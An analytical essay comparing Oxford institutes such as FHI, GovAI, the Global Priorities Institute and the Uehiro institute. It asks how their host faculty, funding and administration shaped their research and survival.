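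The environment statement largely supports Bowerman. The Faculty praised GPI for 15 papers in top journals and the Uehiro Centre for placing its researchers in academic jobs. It praised FHI and the Uehiro Centre together for excellent research, but its details about FHI mostly concerned money, training and public influence. Bostrom, probably the Faculty's most widely read philosopher, does not appear in the statement's long lists of honours, prizes, journal editors and named lectures. He may have had few distinctions of that sort, but that would also suggest that he earned his reputation in other ways.

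The Faculty's plans for permanent posts also followed the usual divisions of philosophy. Since 2014 it had hired in areas such as the philosophy of mind and feminist philosophy, and next it wanted specialists in Indian philosophy, medieval Islamic philosophy and the philosophy of economics. Two exceptions were Dan Zahavi, whose work on the mind has influenced the training of nurses, and Natalie Gold, who has advised the health service on changing people's behaviour. The Faculty wrote that it had appointed them partly to develop impact in new areas.

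## Other Oxford institutes that stayed, left or were built outside the Faculty

If the Faculty shaped the questions its institutes studied, an institute that left should have begun studying different ones, and similar institutes with other hosts should differ from those inside the Faculty. Four other Oxford organisations can be compared with FHI and the Ethics Institute to test this. GovAI left the University in 2021, while the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) stayed in the Faculty until it closed in 2025. The Uehiro Centre, FHI's former neighbour, changed its status in 2024. The Oxford Martin School, FHI's first funder, now has its own AI governance group.

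These cases are weak evidence of how belonging to the Faculty affects an institute. AI became a major political subject soon after GovAI left, so any institute in the field would have received more requests for practical advice in 2025 than in 2020, whoever employed its staff. Leaders and budgets changed too. The institutes also differed before any of them moved. A team that wanted to hire quickly and advise governments had more reason to leave a philosophy faculty than a team of moral philosophers did.

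The institutes also share people. Toby Ord worked at FHI, sits on GovAI's board and now does research at the Oxford Martin School. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher and GPI's first director, wrote a paper with GovAI researchers on how society could adapt to advanced AI. GovAI (2025) lists the paper among its highlights for 2024. Some similarities between the institutes may come from this small circle of friends and colleagues rather than from their hosts.

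### Why GovAI left

Sources give different start dates for GovAI because it had two predecessors. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, a research group on the global politics of AI started at Yale in 2016, a programme at Oxford followed in 2017, and the centre succeeded both in 2018. Allan Dafoe's team at Yale had chosen its subject before it had any connection to Oxford's philosophers. Ben Garfinkel, who now runs GovAI, was a founding member of the Yale group.

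When GovAI announced the move, it explained that Dafoe had been able to take a senior job at DeepMind, but the University had told the team that he could not hold both posts. GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his staying. GovAI added that a nonprofit would have much lower administrative overhead, and that most of GovAI's members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. It did not mention the Faculty restrictions that Sandberg blames.

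Both accounts are probably true. GovAI had good reason to be tactful in 2021, because several people it hoped to involve, including Ord and Garfinkel, still worked at FHI and needed the University's approval. Sandberg was writing after the Faculty had closed his institute. But the DeepMind job is a specific reason, and would have caused a problem even if the Faculty's office had been quick and friendly.

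GovAI's departure is hard to blame on philosophers. Three Oxford professors kept part of their University posts when DeepMind hired them in 2014, so Oxford did not forbid every such arrangement. Dafoe's case was more awkward because he studied how to govern companies like DeepMind. One reader commented on GovAI's announcement, asking how an organisation co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies. GovAI's representative replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the relevant decisions, and that industry would not have a majority on the board. By the time GovAI relaunched, Dafoe was its president, an advisory role, and Garfinkel was acting director.

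GovAI told supporters at the relaunch that its core research activities would "remain largely the same". Its offices were in the same building as FHI's and GPI's, and Garfinkel was still an FHI research fellow and head of FHI's own AI governance team. GovAI planned to expand mostly in other activities, such as a conference, student prizes and more advice to policymakers. In its report for 2021, it said leaving Oxford had given it more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and management, and that it had raised $3.8 million for the coming years.

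GovAI's change of host is the most informative point in the comparison because much else stayed the same. ChatGPT was still about a year away, Open Philanthropy was still a major funder and most of the senior people had stayed. If the Faculty had been holding back a different research agenda, GovAI would probably have announced one then, but it announced nearly the same research with fewer obstacles.

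GovAI had already moved somewhat towards policy work while at Oxford. Answering questions about the announcement, its representative described most of its work as fairly foundational but said that research with concrete advice for policymakers had increased over the previous year or two. The representative attributed this to the field maturing, governments wanting to regulate AI and some staff preferring such work, none of which depended on leaving the Faculty.

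### GovAI's research before and after

While FHI housed it, GovAI's *About us* described its focus as "the political challenges arising from transformative AI", meaning AI whose long-run effects might be as profound as those of the industrial revolution. Its publications for 2021, most of which its researchers must have begun at Oxford, fit that description. The largest group, seven of the 24 main publications, is on political science and international relations. Jeffrey Ding, for example, studied how new technologies help some countries overtake others. Dafoe and Waqar Zaidi examined the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear energy under international control. Two other papers were based on a survey of 524 machine learning researchers, and several were on economics and law.

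By 2025, GovAI described its central focus as the threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security, now and in the future. Its 2025 annual report, GovAI (2026), lists 28 publications. About 12 appear from their titles and summaries to collect or model data, and most of the others to propose rules or technical standards. Great-power rivalry, a prominent topic in 2021, is almost absent from the list. None of the publications is mainly a work of moral philosophy, but the same was true in 2021, when the team had just left the Faculty of Philosophy.

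Some of the newer work is concrete. In a randomised trial, Sam Manning and colleagues found that AI tools raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the legal tasks tested. Amelia Michael compared the cost of building and running a large data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates and found similar totals, which suggests that American companies are building in the Emirates for other reasons, such as subsidies.

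Luca Righetti's report on bioterrorism is closer to the work FHI did. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but it is hard to know how much danger a given test result implies. Righetti supposed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. In his model, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

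These figures are very uncertain, as the six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed them agreed, although their own median estimates were similar. FHI researchers also multiplied small probabilities by enormous losses, but Righetti wrote for a different audience, the companies and governments that have to interpret tests on today's models.

In a related study, Righetti, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and others asked biosecurity experts and forecasters how improvements in language models would affect the risk of an epidemic. They found that models had already passed levels of ability that the experts had not expected until after 2030. Karger and Tetlock had also written one of FHI's last technical reports, on forecasting existential risk, so they could evidently do this kind of research with an institute inside or outside the Faculty.

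GovAI also still works on speculative subjects. By mid-2026 it was featuring work on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months, alongside a survey of how 185 officials use AI in their jobs. Topics like an intelligence explosion once made FHI look eccentric but are now urgent policy questions, so GovAI's shorter horizon owes more to the speed of AI progress than to its move.

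### GovAI's growth

Leaving made a much clearer difference to GovAI's size. At its relaunch it named a core team of ten, including Dafoe, who had a full-time job elsewhere. It had about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024, 30 at the end of that year and 40 at the end of 2025, as many as FHI had at its peak. Its spending almost doubled from $6.07 million in 2024 to $11.9 million in 2025, though the 2025 figure includes the one-off cost of fitting out a London office. The 2025 total is roughly £9 million, twice the yearly maximum of the 2018 awards that FHI had been unable to spend.

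Rising interest in AI would have helped GovAI wherever it was based. Applications for its three-month fellowships rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. GovAI had left Oxford two years before this surge began, so its departure can't be the main cause. But a University department under a hiring freeze could have done very little with 18,000 applicants.

GovAI still needed administrative support after it left. A charity handled its money and legal obligations at first, and GovAI took over this work when it became fully independent in 2024. It more than doubled its operations team that year, then added recruiters, a manager for staff matters and a general counsel. FHI would probably have liked to do the same, but the Faculty's office remained in charge of appointments regardless of how many people FHI employed to follow them up.

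In April 2025 GovAI moved from Oxford to King's Cross in London, citing a larger pool of talent and proximity to policymakers and other organisations. These reasons would apply equally to a policy group leaving Oxford's politics department. Some of what GovAI gained by leaving the Faculty may therefore have come from leaving a university or a small city.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is the best example of the research one would expect from a philosophy faculty. According to its *History of GPI*, it opened in 2018 to study unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, judged impartially. *History of GPI* lists about 100 philosophy papers by the institute's staff and outside contributors to its working paper series. Two thirds of them concern future generations or decisions under uncertainty. It also lists more than 40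 economics papers and about 20 in psychology.

These papers did not all support FHI's conclusions. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), GPI's David Thorstad challenged the idea that reducing the risk of extinction must be astronomically valuable. Suppose that each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and that every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

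v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If humanity removes all of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged, the expected value rises to v/r. The gain is v, the value of a single century, whether r is large or small. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove now, but the future we are protecting will probably be short.

The result depends on the risk never changing. If humanity could become permanently safe after a dangerous period, as Ord hopes in *The Precipice*, getting through that period would be worth far more. The dispute is therefore about how the risk will change, which is partly an empirical question. But Thorstad's argument is as abstract as the one in "Astronomical Waste", and a philosopher can make it without a research team or a contract with an outside firm.

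In November 2024, when GPI was still open, Ough described it as more conventionally academic than FHI, and its record supports this. GPI's people were producing widely cited papers and getting academic jobs, both of which the Faculty already valued. Its researchers published in leading journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Philosophical Quarterly*, and its training scheme for economists sent people on to universities including Stanford, MIT and Chicago.

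The Faculty may not have pushed GPI in this direction, since GPI partly aimed from the start to persuade other academics to take up its questions. GPI's later history also suggests that the Faculty did not insist on theory. The economist Eva Vivalt, who took leave from the University of Toronto to succeed Greaves as director, wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that GPI's economics had so far been largely theoretical and that she wanted more careful empirical work. She also hoped to expand into psychology and to see what GPI could contribute on AI.

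Much of this happened. Of the 19 psychology papers on GPI's list, 14 date from 2025. Several are about whether AI systems could be conscious and how people would react if they were, including a survey of AI researchers and the public. The economics papers include studies of how policymakers respond to evidence. Vivalt might have written some of these in Toronto anyway, since this was already her field. Even so, GPI became noticeably more empirical under a new director while its host stayed the same. A social scientist also ran an institute in the Faculty, which is surprising if senior appointments from other disciplines were nearly impossible.

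GPI closed at the end of July 2025, within nine months of Ough's article. On its farewell page, it gives no reason for closing and mentions no hiring freeze or quarrel with the Faculty, saying only that other researchers will continue much of the work. GPI may not have closed for the same reasons as FHI, since institutes also close because grants end or because their leaders return to other jobs, and Vivalt had only been on leave. Still, GPI's conventional style can't have been enough to keep it open.

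### The Uehiro Centre becomes an institute

The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which the Faculty counted among its research centres in 2021, became the Uehiro Oxford Institute on 1 October 2024. The new institute seems to sit directly under the Humanities Division, which is one level above the Faculty, although neither of the two relevant documents states this explicitly.

The University of Oxford's *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute* gives better evidence of whether the institute is separate from the Faculty. It announces that Thomas Douglas took over from Roger Crisp on 1 October 2026 while the Division, not the Faculty, looks for a permanent director. The institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) adds that Crisp sat on the Humanities Divisional Board. It also mentions teaching undergraduates "for the Faculty of Philosophy", which suggests that the two are separate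 bodies. But it describes one research fellow as working at the Faculty, so they may still share some posts.

The reason for the change is less clear. Crisp says the Japanese foundation the institute is named after makes all of the institute's work possible, and the new status may have been part of the agreement with the foundation. Being under the Division might also make it easier for the institute to work with other disciplines. The change came less than six months after Oxford closed FHI, but neither document connects the two events.

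The institute still does practical ethics, including normative work on concrete, near-term questions. One of its main recent products is a free online tool for museum trustees deciding whether to return an object to the people it came from. The tool takes them through a series of moral questions and records their reasoning. Rebecca Brown, one of the institute's philosophers, spent four months working part-time at Oxfordshire County Council on the ethics of its public health messages.

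The institute is also doing new empirical work. It has a moral psychology laboratory with its own manager, and Joanna Demaree-Cotton is running experiments on how biases affect doctors' respect for patients' choices. Another project, on the ethics of insurers using AI and genetic tests to set prices, will draw on law and economics and hold workshops with people affected. Crisp says the foundation's money allowed the institute to expand into moral psychology and predictive technologies. If so, that money probably did more than the change of host to bring in the psychologists.

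Crisp wants "rigorous philosophical reflection and argument" to underlie everything the institute does. If a philosophy faculty had been restricting its researchers to normative questions, one would expect them to be moving away from philosophy by now, although the institute is only two years old and many of them came from the old Centre.

### AI governance at the Oxford Martin School

Ord is now a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which the political scientist Robert Trager co-directs. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, Trager also leads GovAI's work on international governance and has a post at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. He was already on GovAI's core team when it relaunched in 2021. The Initiative therefore has a host outside philosophy but draws on the network that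 formed around FHI.

In October 2025 the Oxford Martin School gave about £991,000 over three years to another new cross-departmental programme, which seeks alternatives to prison. The psychiatrist Seena Fazel leads a team that includes experts in criminology, law and economics, and Douglas joined from the Uehiro institute to analyse the ethical questions. Philosophers in a team like this contribute one part of the answer and don't set the agenda.

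Two papers from 2025 show the kind of work the Initiative's researchers do, although GovAI lists both as its own publications. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord considers what happens when developers improve AI by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. Some regulations apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. A developer could stay below that threshold and still get a very capable system by using more computation after training, so the regulations might not cover it.

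The other paper is an empirical policy study. Trager, GovAI's Jonas Freund and colleagues worked with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to survey experts on who should decide when an AI system has become too risky. Most agreed that several kinds of organisation should take part, not just the developers. Experts who agree on this principle may still disagree about where to set the limits.

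Ord now works on fairly technical questions of policy, but his move seems to be weak evidence of the host's influence, because his interest in such questions began years earlier. While still at FHI he wrote a report on how the British government manages risk, and in 2022 GovAI published his paper on lessons from the development of the atomic bomb. The new host may have encouraged him to continue.

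### Six institutes compared

The table includes FHI and the Institute for Ethics in AI, which has remained in the Faculty since its launch.

| Institute | Host | Main funding | Main type of question | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Faculty of Philosophy | Oxford Martin School, then mostly Open Philanthropy | Mixed, often about the distant future | Closed in April 2024 |
| GovAI | FHI until 2021, then independent | Open Philanthropy and other donors | Political science, then empirical and policy questions | Left in 2021 and grew to 40 staff |
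| GPI | Faculty of Philosophy | Research grants and donations | Abstract and normative, later more empirical | Closed in July 2025 |
| Uehiro institute | Faculty until 2024, now apparently the Humanities Division | Uehiro Foundation | Normative and near-term | Open and expanding |
| Ethics Institute | Faculty of Philosophy | Schwarzman's gift | Normative and near-term | Open |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Oxford Martin School | Not given | Policy | Open |

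These cases make it unlikely that the Faculty chose its institutes' topics or how far ahead they looked. At the start of 2021 it housed political scientists surveying AI researchers, philosophers calculating the value of the far future, and ethicists concerned with patients. The choices of founders and directors explain this variety much better.

Social scientists could reach senior positions. Dafoe was an associate professor while his team was at FHI, and Vivalt directed GPI. But Dafoe brought a research programme with him and Vivalt kept her job in Toronto, so neither case proves that the Faculty would readily have given a permanent post to an economist whom FHI had found.

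Secure funding seems to have mattered more to an institute's survival than its research subject. The two institutes that have lasted in or near the Faculty each have a single generous benefactor. FHI and GPI relied more on grants and smaller donations, and both have closed. GovAI has done well on donations that could also end, so temporary funding may be especially risky for an institute inside a university, which employs the staff and has to find something to do with them when a grant ends.

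The cases best support the view that the Faculty's administration held back large teams. After 2021 GovAI and FHI shared a building, a major funder and some of their people, but only GovAI could hire freely. By the start of 2024 GovAI had about 20 staff, while FHI's last researchers were waiting for their contracts to run out. GovAI also had different managers and a subject that had become more fashionable, so the hiring freeze can't explain the whole gap. But most of the Faculty's AI policy researchers left, and there is little sign that the Faculty had been making their work more philosophical.
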